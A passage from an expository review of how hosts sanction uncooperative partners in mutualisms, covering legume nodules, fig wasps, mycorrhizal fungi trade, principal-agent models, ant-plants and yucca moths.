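The plants did penalise mixed nodules as a whole, nearly as heavily as nodules with only the non-fixing mutant. Mixed nodules had about 7 million fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the fixing strain, and about 0.7 million more than mutant-only nodules. Their undifferentiated bacteria were also about as small as those in mutant-only nodules.

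Underwood and colleagues conclude that sharing a nodule is a poor strategy for a cheater. A cheater that occupies a substantial part of the nodule lowers the nodule's output so much that the host sanctions all of it, including the cheater. One that occupies a small part may escape the sanction, but it will leave few descendants from that nodule.

The counts of undifferentiated bacteria partly support this. The two strains in a mixed nodule had fewer of these bacteria combined than the mutant had in a nodule of its own, so sharing had not increased the mutant's numbers by day 28. But within mixed nodules, the mutant had significantly more of them than the fixing strain. Day 28 is too early to tell which strain would have left more descendants, because bacteria in sanctioned pea nodules die off later. If the mutant remained more numerous, the sanction would not favour fixation within the nodule,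 and it would have harmed the fixing strain because the mutant did not fix nitrogen.

### Plants that penalise individual cells

Some other legumes do seem to treat the two strains differently. Daubech, Remigi and colleagues (2017), in *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, gave *Mimosa pudica* equal numbers of a fixing strain and a mutant that lacked one gene for the nitrogen-fixing enzyme. In mixed nodules, the two strains were equally common after 14 days, but after 35 days the fixing strain was about 80 times as common. A dye that stains dead cells showed that the mutant's bacteroids had died while the fixing strain's were still alive in the next sector. About a fifth of the bacteroids in this species can resume growth, so these deaths directly reduce the mutant's number of descendants.

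Underwood and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of two other legumes, *Lotus japonicus* and *Acmispon strigosus*. In it, Regus and colleagues found that plant cells containing an ineffective strain aged and died early, even in nodules that also housed an effective one.

The plant need not have an elaborate response to individual cells. Daubech and colleagues point out that a plant cell whose bacteria supply no nitrogen might simply degenerate, along with its bacteria, which would be partner fidelity feedback inside a single cell. Either way, the loss falls on the strain that failed to fix nitrogen, which is what matters for selection.

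Denison suggested in 2000 that peas may lack this response because killing bacteroids that cannot reproduce would achieve little. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Soybean bacteroids can reproduce, yet a 2020 study that Underwood and colleagues cite found no significant metabolic difference between the sectors of mixed soybean nodules. Metabolism is only indirect evidence, however, and the soybean result would be more convincing with counts of surviving bacteria.

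### Peas under attack by aphids

A larger experiment found that peas can favour the better strain within a mixed nodule. *Managing Friends and Foes* measured the area occupied by the fixing and non-fixing strains in 1,040 mixed nodules on 72 plants. On plants without aphids, the fixing strain occupied 39% more area than the non-fixing strain in the same nodule.

Other plants had aphids on their shoots for three days, two weeks before the harvest. In their mixed nodules, the areas occupied by the two strains did not differ detectably, whether or not the aphids carried a plant virus. Sanctions between nodules persisted, and nodules with only the fixing strain were still significantly larger than those with only the non-fixer. Defending against aphids may use resources or signals that the plant also needs for sanctions within nodules. In line with this, plants that favoured the fixing strain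 more strongly within mixed nodules also had more virus in their leaves. That result comes from only 20 plants, barely reached statistical significance, and does not show which caused which. Sanctions between nodules may also change more slowly, so two weeks might have been too short to see them weaken.

Several differences could explain why the two pea studies disagree:

- **Sample size.** The aphid study had 343 mixed nodules on aphid-free plants, compared with 21 in the other study. In those 21, the bacteroid counts and the sizes of the undifferentiated bacteria both leaned slightly towards the fixing strain. A strong cell-level sanction would probably have shown up, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed.
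- **Timing.** Underwood and colleagues counted cells after four weeks, while the aphid study measured nodules about six weeks after inoculation. In *Mimosa*, the gap between the strains appeared only after the second week.
- **The mutant.** The non-fixing strain in the aphid study could not take up the organic acids that are a bacteroid's main food. It can live on other compounds, but it may have occupied less space because it fed less well.
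- **Image analysis.** The software sometimes read two touching nodules as one mixed nodule. Since fixing nodules were larger, such errors would look like a sanction within a nodule.

The last of these does not explain the effect of aphids, because separate nodules still differed in size on the attacked plants. A feeding handicap should also have persisted, unless the aphids removed so much sugar that the fixing strain lost its advantage. The simplest reading of both studies is that peas impose strong sanctions between nodules, but only weak and easily disrupted sanctions, if any, within them.

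### How often strains share a nodule

In the aphid study, 15% of nodules were mixed, and Underwood and colleagues cite earlier work that found more than 20%. In *Mimosa*, about 3% were mixed when each plant received a million bacteria, and about 20% when each received ten thousand times as many and grew on a plate instead of in a tube. Jandér and colleagues give a range of 7–74% for laboratory studies of legumes.

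Experiments with two strains undercount the nodules started by more than one cell. If two cells drawn at random from an equal mixture start a nodule, they belong to the same strain half the time, and the nodule looks unmixed. If 15% of nodules looked mixed, that would mean two cells had started about 30% of all nodules. In soil with many strains, most of those two-cell nodules would contain two strains. But roots in soil may meet fewer suitable bacteria than experimenters add, which would make shared nodules rarer.

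*Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* (Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2007) reports that mixed nodules were common in annual lupines in the field, based on DNA fingerprints of several bacteria from each nodule. It also reports that rhizobia that interfere with ethylene, a plant hormone, accumulated more resources in nodules. Some strains may therefore avoid sanctions by disrupting the host's response instead of sharing a nodule with better fixers.

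Sanctions can work quickly when few nodules are mixed. Daubech and colleagues started with a population in which 1% of the bacteria fixed nitrogen, gave it to 20 *Mimosa* plants, and used the bacteria from the plants' nodules to infect the next 20. After four rounds of 35 days, nearly all the bacteria were fixers. With rounds of 21 days, fixers increased more slowly because the sanctions had less time to take effect. A plant that keeps strains in separate nodules therefore needs no cell-level sanction, and *Managing Friends and Foes* suggests breeding crops that separate strains this way.

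### Fig trees and wasps without pollen

Fig trees face the problem of telling which of their pollinators contributed, and researchers can count how many offspring each pollinator leaves. A fig is a hollow structure lined with hundreds of tiny flowers. One or more female wasps crawl in, pollinate the flowers, lay eggs in some of them and die inside. Each flower can produce either a seed or a wasp. The wasps' daughters leave with pollen and look for another tree.

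In some fig species, pollination is passive because the flowers make so much pollen that it covers the departing wasps. In others, the wasps actively collect pollen in special pockets and later spread it with their front legs. These trees need less pollen, but the wasps spend 2–5% of their time in the new fig on this task, and the tree gets no seeds from a wasp that skips any step.

Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, compared four actively and two passively pollinated fig species in Panama. They produced pollen-free wasps by removing the male flowers before the wasps could collect pollen, then put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig. In the actively pollinated species, the trees aborted more unpollinated figs than pollinated ones, killing all the larvae inside, and fewer wasps emerged from the unpollinated figs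 that ripened.

The penalty varied widely among fig species. In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs were 2.8% as likely to ripen as pollinated ones, and those that did ripen produced 4.9% as many wasps. A pollen-free wasp therefore had about 0.14% of a pollinator's reproductive success, which gives a sanction strength of 0.999. In *Ficus popenoei*, it had about 67%, which gives a strength of 0.33. The passively pollinated species imposed no penalty, but all 2,151 wild wasps examined from them carried pollen.

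Pollen-free wasps were rarer where sanctions were stronger, from 0.3% of wild wasps in *F. citrifolia* to 5% in *F. popenoei*. The correlation was almost perfect but rested on only four species. A fifth, which Jandér measured later, fits it too. This is what one would expect if sanctions keep such wasps rare, but nobody knew whether daughters inherited the tendency to carry no pollen, or whether wild wasps gained anything by it. Wasps that gain nothing by it are ineffective partners rather than cheaters.

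### When wasps share a fig

A wasp placed alone in a fig faces the full penalty for not pollinating it, but wild wasps often share figs. In the 2012 study, Jandér and colleagues put two wasps into each *Ficus nymphaeifolia* fig, with pollen on both, neither or only one of them. For the 28 figs in which only one wasp carried pollen, they used DNA to identify the mother of each offspring in a sample.

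The pollen-free wasps produced at least half of the offspring on average, and their offspring were not significantly smaller. They also left more offspring than pollen-free wasps that shared a fig with each other. The tree evidently responded to the whole fig rather than to individual flowers. Jandér and colleagues think it unlikely that the pollen-free wasps succeeded by laying in flowers the other wasp had already pollinated, because this would have left them fewer flowers.

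One pollinator may not always be enough to prevent the penalty entirely. On one tree, which had only 12 figs, a pollinator did significantly better when its companion also brought pollen. The difference was not significant on the other tree, which had most of the figs.

If a pollen-free wasp escapes completely whenever it shares a fig, its expected penalty is the sanction strength multiplied by its chance of being alone:

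| Fig species | Sanction strength | Wasps alone in a fig | Expected penalty | Wild wasps without pollen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F. citrifolia* | 0.999 | 52% | 0.52 | 0.3% |
| *F. nymphaeifolia* | 0.84 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 0.56 | 71% | 0.40 | 1.0% |
| *F. popenoei* | 0.33 | 7% | 0.02 | 5.0% |

Sanctions are about three times as strong in *F. citrifolia* as in *F. popenoei*, but the expected penalty is more than twenty times as large. In *F. popenoei*, a tendency to skip pollination could begin to spread if pollinating used up just over 2% of a wasp's reproduction. In *F. citrifolia*, pollinating would have to use up more than half. However, a higher expected penalty does not always mean fewer pollen-free wasps. They are more common in *F. obtusifolia* than in *F. nymphaeifolia*, even though the expected penalty is twice as high in *F. obtusifolia*.

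Sharing figs with pollinators need not let pollen-free wasps take over, because the more common they become, the less often a pollinator's presence protects them from sanctions. Suppose every fig holds two wasps, one pollinator is enough to prevent a penalty, and a fig without pollen halves the reproduction of both wasps. If 2% of wasps carry no pollen, each of them has a 2% chance of a pollen-free companion and loses 1% of its reproduction on average. If pollinating reduces a wasp's reproduction by 5%, pollen-free wasps spread until they make up 10% of the population, where their average loss is also 5%. Sanctions on whole figs can therefore limit cheaters without eliminating them.

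A penalty on a whole fig can still affect some of the wasps inside more than others. *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014) reports that in *Ficus racemosa*, abortion depends on the number of pollinators as well as on whether they bring pollen. In figs without pollen, the penalty begins soon after the eggs are laid and affects daughters more than sons. That limits what a pollen-free wasp can gain by adjusting the sex ratio of its offspring, but it does not identify which mother failed to pollinate.

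A host that deals with several partners at once would always benefit from more precise sanctions if precision had no drawbacks. Jandér and colleagues expect hosts to evolve it only where partners share hosts and cheat often enough for the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Sometimes another partner punishes the cheater instead. Cleaner fish often work in pairs, and when one cheats by biting a client, the client usually leaves and both cleaners lose a meal. The male often punishes the female when she cheats, and pairs cheat less than cleaners working alone.

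## Trade between plants and mycorrhizal fungi

The fungi in most plants' roots can connect to several plants at once, unlike rhizobia in a nodule or wasps in a fig, which are confined to one host. One plant also usually houses several fungi, so either partner could send more resources to those that supply it well and less to the rest. Kiers and van der Heijden (2006), in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*, noted that this partnership has lasted about 450 million years without the constraints that biologists usually credit with stabilising mutualisms.

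Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi grow as networks of fine threads called hyphae, which spread from the root into the soil and collect phosphorus and other nutrients. Inside root cells, they form tiny branching structures called arbuscules. A plant membrane surrounds each arbuscule, and the two partners exchange resources across it. The fungus gets all its carbon from plants, as sugars and fats. According to *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* (Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues, 2026), about 70% of plant species have these fungi. Plants give them an average of 6% of the carbon they fix and get up to 80% of their phosphorus in return. *Mycorrhizal fungi control phosphorus value in trade symbiosis with host roots* defines the exchange rate as the carbon a fungus receives for each unit of phosphorus it provides, so a high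 rate favours the fungus.

### Reciprocal rewards

In 2011, Toby Kiers and colleagues published the best-known evidence that plants and fungi both respond to what they receive, in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*. They grew barrel medic with three closely related fungi: *Glomus intraradices*, which passes phosphorus to plants readily, and *G. aggregatum* and *G. custos*, which pass on less. According to MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi*, the researchers supplied the plants with carbon dioxide containing carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, and measured how much reached the RNA of each fungus. The more cooperative species had received more. Discover's *The world's biggest market (and it's underground)* reports that this was true even when different fungi shared a single root.

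The plants might have been responding to some other difference between the species. To rule this out, the researchers varied the supplies of a single species, using dishes with three compartments. They used root cultures instead of whole plants. These are roots that grow without a shoot and live on sugar in the gel.

In one version, researchers connected a root culture to two fungi of the same species, only one of which had phosphate. The fungus with phosphate received significantly more of the root's carbon when the species was *G. intraradices*, but phosphate made no significant difference when it was *G. aggregatum*. In the reverse version, they connected a fungus to two root cultures, only one of which received added sucrose. Both species moved more phosphorus into their arbuscules in the root with added sucrose.

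However, phosphorus in an arbuscule is still inside the fungus. Fungi store phosphate by linking it into chains. *G. intraradices* kept more of its phosphate in short chains, which are readily available to the plant, while *G. aggregatum* kept more in long chains, which the plant cannot use. This hoarding, as biologists call it, may explain why phosphate did not bring *G. aggregatum* more carbon, since less of the phosphate would have reached the root.

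Alastair Fitter, a biologist who was not involved, told The Scientist that the work contradicted the widely accepted view that the plant controls the partnership. A separate 2011 experiment cited by Bisot and colleagues also suggests that fungi can withhold phosphorus, because they accumulated more nutrients in their hyphae and spores when their host had less carbon.

### Moving phosphorus to where it is scarce

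A fungal network can stretch for metres through soil that is rich in phosphorus in some places and poor in others. *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus* (Whiteside, Werner and colleagues, 2019) examined how this unevenness affects trade. The researchers grew a carrot root culture with *Rhizophagus irregularis*, the name later papers use for the more cooperative fungus in the 2011 experiments. Hyphae, but not roots, could cross into two other compartments. Every dish contained the same total added phosphorus, split 90:10, 70:30 or 50:50 between these compartments. The researchers tagged the phosphorus with fluorescent nanoparticles of a different colour for each compartment.

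After 60 days, the roots in the 90:10 dishes had received the most phosphorus per milligram, although neither the roots nor the fungi grew significantly larger than in the other dishes. In the 50:50 dishes, the fungi kept more phosphorus in their hyphae and had larger storage compartments. The effect on storage was clear, but the effect on transfer to the root was only just statistically significant.

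Phosphorus also moved within the network. In the unequal dishes, more travelled from the rich compartment to the poor one than the other way, while the 50:50 dishes had no significant net movement. In a separate experiment, the contents of the hyphae moved at about 19 micrometres a second on average. The fastest particles exceeded 50 micrometres a second, roughly a hundred times the speed expected from diffusion, and the flow often reversed within seconds.

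Whiteside and colleagues suggest that the fungus moves phosphorus to where it can get more carbon in return. They estimated the exchange rate by dividing the amount of fungus in each compartment by the phosphorus it had sent to the root. The rate was higher in the phosphorus-poor compartments, but this could happen even if the root returned the same amount of carbon for every unit of phosphorus. Suppose the rich side delivers 8 units of phosphorus and the poor side 2, and the root returns enough carbon to build 0.2 milligrams of fungus for each unit. If the fungus spreads this carbon evenly, each side grows by 1 milligram. The calculated rate is then 0.125 milligrams per unit on the rich side and 0.5 on the poor side.

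Whiteside and colleagues acknowledge that they need better data on how fungi redistribute carbon. The poor compartment had no roots, so the fungus could not trade phosphorus there and may simply have been supplying its own hyphae. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fungi store and redistribute phosphorus according to local supply, but weaker evidence that they do so to get more carbon per unit of phosphorus.

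### Unequal terms of trade

If fungi send more phosphorus to plants that provide more carbon, the better provider should do well when two plants share a fungus. *Regulation of plants' phosphate uptake in common mycorrhizal networks* (Walder, Boller and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which the opposite happened. Sorghum supplied most of the carbon to a fungus it shared with flax but gained little from it. With some species of fungus, flax took most of the nutrients. When grown beside sorghum, flax got twice as much phosphorus from the fungus as it did beside another flax plant, while sorghum got much less beside flax than beside another sorghum plant.

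Walder and colleagues looked for an explanation in the genes that control phosphate transport. One fungal gene was much less active in sorghum roots when flax was the neighbour, and its activity tended to rise with the amount of phosphorus sorghum received. But in flax, phosphorus uptake doubled without any change in this gene's activity. They suggest that the fungus may regulate the trade with some plants, while other plants regulate it themselves. This is speculative, since the correlation in sorghum came from only 12 samples.

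*Mycorrhiza governs plant-plant interactions through preferential allocation of shared nutritional resources*, a study of two related grasses, suggests that plants that give more carbon do not necessarily get proportionally more nutrients. If all the plants connected to a fungus provide little carbon, the fungus may have to keep supplying them with nutrients because it has no other source of carbon.

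*What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?* (Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues, 2024) reviews the dispute that followed. In 2015, Walder and van der Heijden argued that reciprocal rewards play a fairly small part in the trade, and that the exchange depends more on which species are involved. They noted that some fungi are parasitic, that most partners are not specific to one another, and that a plant in a shared network may be unable to monitor what each fungus supplies. Kiers and colleagues replied in 2016 that market models do not require tightly matched exchanges, allow for cheating, and predict that rewards and preferences will vary.

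The reply is right that a market does not guarantee equal returns. In Noë and Hammerstein's model, for example, members of the more numerous class get worse terms. But the reply does not explain why a fungus connected to both plants sent more to the one that gave it less carbon. Other critics have objected that market models are hard to test because they allow so many outcomes.

### Surplus carbon

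A more basic objection is that plants may not be giving fungi carbon in exchange for nutrients. Shortages of water or nutrients often slow a plant's growth more than its photosynthesis, leaving it with carbon it cannot use to grow. According to the surplus carbon hypotheses that Bunn and colleagues review, this carbon flows wherever fungi use it fastest, whether or not those fungi supply nutrients. In one version, the plant still benefits because the fungi act as an extension of its roots. In another, the plant is only disposing of carbon that would otherwise interfere with photosynthesis, and any nutrients it receives are incidental.

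Bunn and colleagues combined data from 43 papers on shading to test whether feeding fungi reduces plant growth. Shaded plants grew more with fungi than without them. Shade leaves plants short of carbon, so they should have grown less with fungi if the fungi were taking carbon they needed. When shaded plants also received fertiliser, the fungi made no clear difference to growth.

The result without fertiliser shows only that the benefits of having fungi outweighed any harm from losing carbon. The result with fertiliser is more informative, because the fungi's nutrients should have been less useful to those plants and any harm easier to see. But it came from only nine papers, and fertilised plants may give their fungi less carbon. Bunn and colleagues also point out that growth is an incomplete measure, since plants can store carbon that helps them survive later.

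Even if the carbon is surplus, a plant could gain by favouring better fungi. Suppose it has 20 units of carbon that it cannot use for growth. One fungus returns 1 unit of phosphorus for every 5 units of carbon, and another returns 1 for every 10. Giving all the carbon to the better fungus brings in 4 units of phosphorus, while splitting it equally brings in 3. Surplus carbon would remove the plant's incentive to stop feeding fungi altogether, as in the model by Grasso and colleagues, but not its incentive to choose between them.

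### Reward or demand?

Bunn and colleagues found 13 papers that compared how much carbon a plant sent to different fungal species. Plants sent more carbon to the fungus that supplied more nutrients in eight trials but not in seven. The eight positive results are ambiguous, because the better supplier may also have been larger or more active and so used carbon faster. To tell whether plants were rewarding the better supplier, researchers would have to measure all the carbon each fungus received, including what it respired, and none of the studies did this.

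Varying the phosphate supply of a single species, as in the three-compartment dishes, avoids differences between species, but a fungus with more phosphate may still become more active and draw in more carbon, even if the root does not respond to the phosphorus it receives. The results for *G. aggregatum* count somewhat against this explanation, since phosphate did not bring it significantly more carbon. But phosphate might stimulate that species' growth less.

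Research on ectomycorrhizal fungi, a different group that mostly lives on tree roots, offers another explanation. *Digging Deeper* describes a pine experiment in which root tips with more nitrogen received more carbon, even when they had no fungus. The pines may therefore have been sending carbon towards nitrogen, whatever its source. This response could still favour fungi that deliver nitrogen, without the plant having to assess them.

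Sugar transport, as far as it is understood, also fits the demand explanation. Sugars seem to leave root cells passively through channels, and the fungus then pumps them in. The faster it takes them up, the more can flow out. Bunn and colleagues found no evidence that the nutrients a fungus delivers directly control these channels. Plants could have more control over the supply of fats, because they actively pump out at least some of them and the fungi cannot make their own. Nobody has yet shown that this pumping depends on the nutrients a fungus delivers.

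Bunn and colleagues propose testing the two explanations with a fungus that uses the most carbon but is not the best supplier of nutrients. More carbon should go to a competitor that supplies more nutrients if plants reward suppliers, but to the fungus that uses the most carbon if demand determines the flow.

### Can either side impose a sanction?

In *From invitation to eviction*, Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026) accept that plants can send more carbon to fungi that contribute more, but find too little evidence that plants assess individual arbuscules and keep or dismantle them accordingly. To show this, researchers would need to measure what a fungus delivers through an arbuscule, how the plant responds and what happens to that same arbuscule. To demonstrate a sanction, they would also need to show, as with rhizobia, that the fungus grew or reproduced less.

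In barrel medic plants that lack the protein for taking up phosphate from arbuscules, the arbuscules degenerate early, which suggests that an arbuscule lasts longer if phosphate passes through it. But the mutation changes the plant's ability to take up phosphate, not how much phosphate the fungus supplies. Losing one arbuscule may also do little harm to a fungus that has many others.

Mixed infections make sanctions harder, as they do in nodules. A 5-centimetre piece of root can contain at least four kinds of arbuscular mycorrhizal fungus. Bunn and colleagues cite experiments in which plants sent more carbon to the better fungus when the fungi occupied separate parts of the roots, but not when they were mixed. In barrel medic, however, plants could favour one fungus within a shared root. Plants may differ in how finely they can direct carbon, or the more cooperative fungus in barrel medic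 may have had a higher demand for carbon.

A fungus that gets too little carbon from one plant can also feed from another. Fungi can colonise mutant plants that cannot supply them with fats, provided the fungi are also connected to a normal plant. A plant that stops feeding a fungus may therefore do it little harm if neighbouring plants continue to feed it.

Fungi might also gain leverage by making plants more dependent on them. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* models fungi that can give up some fitness to reduce how much phosphorus plants take up for themselves. Withholding phosphorus would then harm the plant more.

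### From root cultures to soil

Root cultures let researchers control what each partner receives. But they have no leaves and live on added sugar, so they cannot show whether a whole plant has surplus carbon or how it would divide carbon between its shoots and its fungi. Most also contain only one species of fungus and none of the microbes that live around hyphae in soil.

Bisot and colleagues used carrot root cultures to follow the exchange over time. They photographed growing networks of five fungal strains, typically every two hours, and estimated the carbon used from the volume of the hyphae and spores. They estimated phosphorus delivery from the hyphae's surface area, after checking with direct measurements how the two were related. On average, the fungi used about 3 grams of carbon for each gram of phosphorus they delivered. Bisot and colleagues also estimate that at least 85% of the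 phosphorus the fungi absorbed had reached the root after about 100 hours, which suggests that the fungi kept little of it.

The ratio of carbon to phosphorus was similar for all five strains, even though some grew densely and others spread fast. When the researchers cut the available phosphorus to roughly a third, one strain's networks grew about half as dense, but the ratio barely changed. Some correlation was expected, because volume and surface area both increase as a network grows. But in the researchers' model of a spreading network, the ratio would have fallen over time if the fungi had not also put carbon into spores.

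The ratio did differ between the two types of carrot root. This difference could partly explain the flax and sorghum results, since two plants might trade at different rates even if each sends more carbon when it receives more phosphorus. But Bisot and colleagues grew each root on its own, so their experiment does not show why a fungus connected to two plants would favour the one that gives it less carbon.

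Bisot and colleagues interpret the steady ratio as reciprocal exchange. But they estimated how much carbon the fungi used and did not measure whether the roots adjusted the supply. The ratio could also have stayed steady because more phosphorus allowed the fungi to grow faster and so draw in more carbon.

There is less evidence from soil. Bisot and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lekberg and colleagues that used radioactive tracers and found that plants receiving more phosphorus also sent more carbon to their fungi. The exchange rate depended on the environment and differed among plants growing together. This correlation supports a link between the two flows outside root cultures, but it does not establish whether the plants were rewarding the fungi or the more active fungi were drawing more carbon. Bisot and colleagues say it is unknown whether the steady ratio they found holds under natural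 conditions, where microbes on the hyphae also help take up nutrients.

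## Whether sanctions evolved as punishment

When a legume cuts supplies to a nodule that fixes little nitrogen, the bacterial strain inside leaves fewer descendants. Biologists disagree about why this response evolved. Natural selection may have favored it because it kept the plant's partners cooperative. Or plants may withdraw resources from any part that gives a poor return, such as a damaged flower or an idle nodule, with cheaters suffering because they live in those parts. Most sanction experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because they measure harm to the symbiont, which both predict.

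The disagreement is partly about words. Archetti and colleagues reserve "host sanction" for a response that evolved from scratch to maintain a mutualism. If the response is an older, general-purpose reaction to setbacks, they call it partner fidelity feedback. Others use "sanction" regardless of how the response originated. Jandér and Herre (2016), for example, define host sanctions as mechanisms that reduce the fitness of uncooperative symbionts.

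### Paying for hidden effort

Economists have a model of how an employer, called the principal, can get a worker, called the agent, to work when nobody can watch them do it. If the employer could see effort, a contract could specify how much to supply and what it pays. Collins explains in *Principal-agent problem* that employers usually cannot see effort without some expense, and that output is an imperfect guide to effort because other things affect it too.

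Suppose a project is worth 20 to the employer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80% of the time if the worker works hard and 40% of the time if the worker slacks. Hard work costs the worker 2, and the worker's best alternative job is worth 2. A flat wage of 2 keeps the worker but gives them no reason to work hard, so the employer earns 0.4 × 20 − 2, or 6.

If the employer pays only for success, hard work raises the chance of a bonus by 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the bonus exceeds 5. With a bonus of 6, a hard worker nets 0.8 × 6 − 2, or 2.8, and a slacker nets 2.4, so the worker works hard and the employer earns 0.8 × (20 − 6), or 11.2. The employer still doesn't know who worked hard, so one hard worker in five gets nothing and two slackers in five get the bonus.

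This kind of model suits plants and animals because they cannot sign contracts. *A biological employment model of reproductive inequality* applies it to a dominant male that gives a subordinate conditional access to a resource. What the subordinate could achieve elsewhere corresponds to a worker's alternative job. In a legume, the hidden effort is what the bacteria do with the plant's carbon, and the output is the nitrogen the plant receives.

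The model does not specify why an employer would carry out a penalty. One employer might close any workshop that no longer covers its rent, whether the workers slacked or a flood ruined the stock. This gives the workers a reason to keep the business profitable, even though the employer is only trying to save rent. Another employer might dismiss a slacker who still brings in 3 more than his wage and cannot be replaced. That dismissal loses the employer 3, so it makes sense only if the threat of it makes people work harder. Game theorists use the term commitment for sticking to a threat even when carrying it out is a loss.

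### Why costly punishment rarely gets started

In *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?* (2010), Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues used the theory of employment contracts to distinguish partner fidelity feedback from host sanctions. They defined partner fidelity feedback as the host doing whatever is best for its own future growth and reproduction, and host sanctions as the host inferring how the symbiont has behaved and punishing cheaters at some cost to itself. They modelled hosts and symbionts evolving together and found that costly punishment was unlikely to evolve in hosts that did not already have it.

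Suppose cheating saves a symbiont 0.1 units of fitness. A punishing host takes 0.5 units from each cheater and loses 0.05 units of its own fitness each time. The symbionts cannot tell which hosts punish. If one host in a hundred does, a cheater loses 0.005 units on average, which is less than the 0.1 units it saves, so selection still favors cheating and the symbionts do not change. The rare punisher therefore loses fitness and gains nothing in return.

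Cooperation becomes the better strategy for symbionts only once more than one host in five punishes. Selection works against punishers below that threshold, so they could become that common only by chance. Even above it, hosts that never punish can also pick up the improved symbionts, so punishers have no advantage over them and a small disadvantage whenever a cheater appears.

A host that drops parts because they have become unprofitable avoids this problem. It saves resources at once, even if no other host does the same and its partners never change. This trait could have spread among plants long before they had any symbionts to sanction.

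The example depends on symbionts that cannot adjust to the host they are in. Cleaner fish do adjust to clients that chase them, so a client can gain more from punishing them than it loses. A plant might also benefit through its offspring if its seeds sprout nearby and meet the bacteria it has favoured. Neither possibility makes costly punishment likely in legumes, but both limit how far the model's result applies.

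### Is the response specific to cheating?

According to the Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010), the researchers used contract theory to design two tests of how a mutualism evolved. In practice, the evidence comes from two comparisons. An experimenter can impose the loss that a cheater would cause without any cheating, or find a partner that exploits the host without triggering that loss. A host that follows a general rule should respond only in the first case, while a host whose response is aimed at cheaters should respond only in the second. Frederickson, one of the researchers, told the Gazette that the host seems to treat a cheater "like any other environmental setback, such as infertile soil".

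Legumes fit the general rule in at least one respect. They shut down nodules when they can get enough nitrogen from the soil, even though the rhizobia at first keep fixing nitrogen. The bacteria haven't cheated, but the plant no longer needs the nitrogen they supply. The barrel medic plants that Chen and colleagues fertilised reacted this way.

Edwards, Hassall and colleagues (2006), in *Selection for protection in an ant-plant mutualism*, studied another case, *Cordia nodosa*, a tree that houses ants in swellings on its stems. The ants patrol new shoots and keep off leaf-eating insects. The researchers cut leaves from patrolled shoots to imitate the damage insects do when ants fail to protect a shoot. The swellings on those shoots grew less and died more often than those on undamaged shoots, so ants that failed to protect their shoots would lose housing.

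Edwards and colleagues called this a host sanction. Four years later one of them, Douglas Yu, and other researchers argued that such responses are feedback. According to Denim and Tweed's *What keeps mutualists honest* (2010), their argument about acacias is that plants without ants also kill off badly damaged branches to save resources. Ants tend to live on the youngest shoots, which are the most vulnerable to insects, so ants that neglect their work risk losing their own homes this way.

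The comparison with plants that have no ants is the most persuasive part, because artificial damage alone cannot show why the response evolved. It shows only that the plant does not need to recognise a cheater. In the worked example, the employer withholds the bonus after every failure, including failures that were nobody's fault, in order to encourage effort. A plant that had evolved to punish cheaters might likewise be able to detect only damage or a shortage of nitrogen. It would then respond to damage from scissors as it would to damage that cheating ants had failed to prevent.

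### Yuccas and their moths

Biologists had long regarded yuccas as one of the clearest cases of punishment. Yucca moths pollinate the plants, and their larvae eat some of the seeds. Pellmyr (2003), in *Yuccas, Yucca Moths, and Coevolution*, describes how a female collects pollen with tentacles on her mouthparts. Her load can approach 10,000 grains and nearly 10% of her weight. She cuts into a flower's ovary to lay an egg, then climbs to the stigma and places pollen on it. A moth could exploit the plant by laying too many eggs or leaving too little pollen.

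Yuccas are more likely to drop flowers that hold many eggs or have received little pollen, and everything inside a dropped flower dies. Yuccas keep only about 20% of their fruit in any case. A plant that can ripen 20 fruits from 100 flowers therefore loses nothing by dropping the worst 80, and it gains seeds if the ones it keeps are in better condition. Dropping flowers had looked like punishment that also harmed the plant, because a dropped flower produces no seeds.

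Damage to the ovules, the structures that become seeds, triggers the plant to drop flowers. The moth *Tegeticula yuccasella* wounds some ovules when she pierces the ovary. To separate the effect of the wounds from that of the eggs, experimenters wounded flowers of *Yucca filamentosa* by hand. The plants dropped significantly more of these flowers, even when the wounds injured only 4–8% of the ovules. Moth eggs placed on ovules in culture did not make the ovules less viable. Weyl and colleagues argued that if dropping flowers were punishment, eggs alone should cause it.

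A second moth on the same yucca, *Tegeticula cassandra*, provides the opposite comparison, with eggs but no wounds. It lays its eggs less than a millimetre below the surface and does not damage the ovules. Segraves (2003), in *Understanding Stability in Mutualisms*, found an average of 6.7 *T. cassandra* eggs per flower, compared with 2.9 for *T. yuccasella*, and concluded that the plant cannot regulate the number of *T. cassandra* eggs. Each *T. cassandra* larva that matured ate about 15% of the seeds in its fruit. If every egg in an average flower had produced a mature larva, the larvae would have eaten all the seeds.

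Only 5–11% of the eggs survive that long, and Segraves tested two possible reasons. Keeping ants off the plants made no difference, but covering the flowers with small mesh bags, which made the air around them slightly more humid, increased survival. The bags had no effect on *T. yuccasella*, whose eggs lie protected inside the ovary. Dry air therefore seems to protect the yucca from many of the larvae that its own response does not remove.

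The contrast between the moths is consistent with a general reaction to damage. It is weaker evidence that yuccas never evolved a more specific response, because a plant gains little by removing eggs that mostly dry out anyway.

Yuccas also drop flowers for reasons unrelated to how their pollinators behave. Huth and Pellmyr (1997) found that beetle feeding was a large cause of flower loss in *Y. filamentosa*, and that whether a flower survived also depended on its position. In *Y. glauca*, a moth can lose her eggs simply because she arrived late, since flowers that open late near the tip are more likely to fall if fruits are already growing lower down (Jadeja and Tenhumberg 2017, *Nursery pollinator shifts oviposition strategy in response to probability of flower abortion*).

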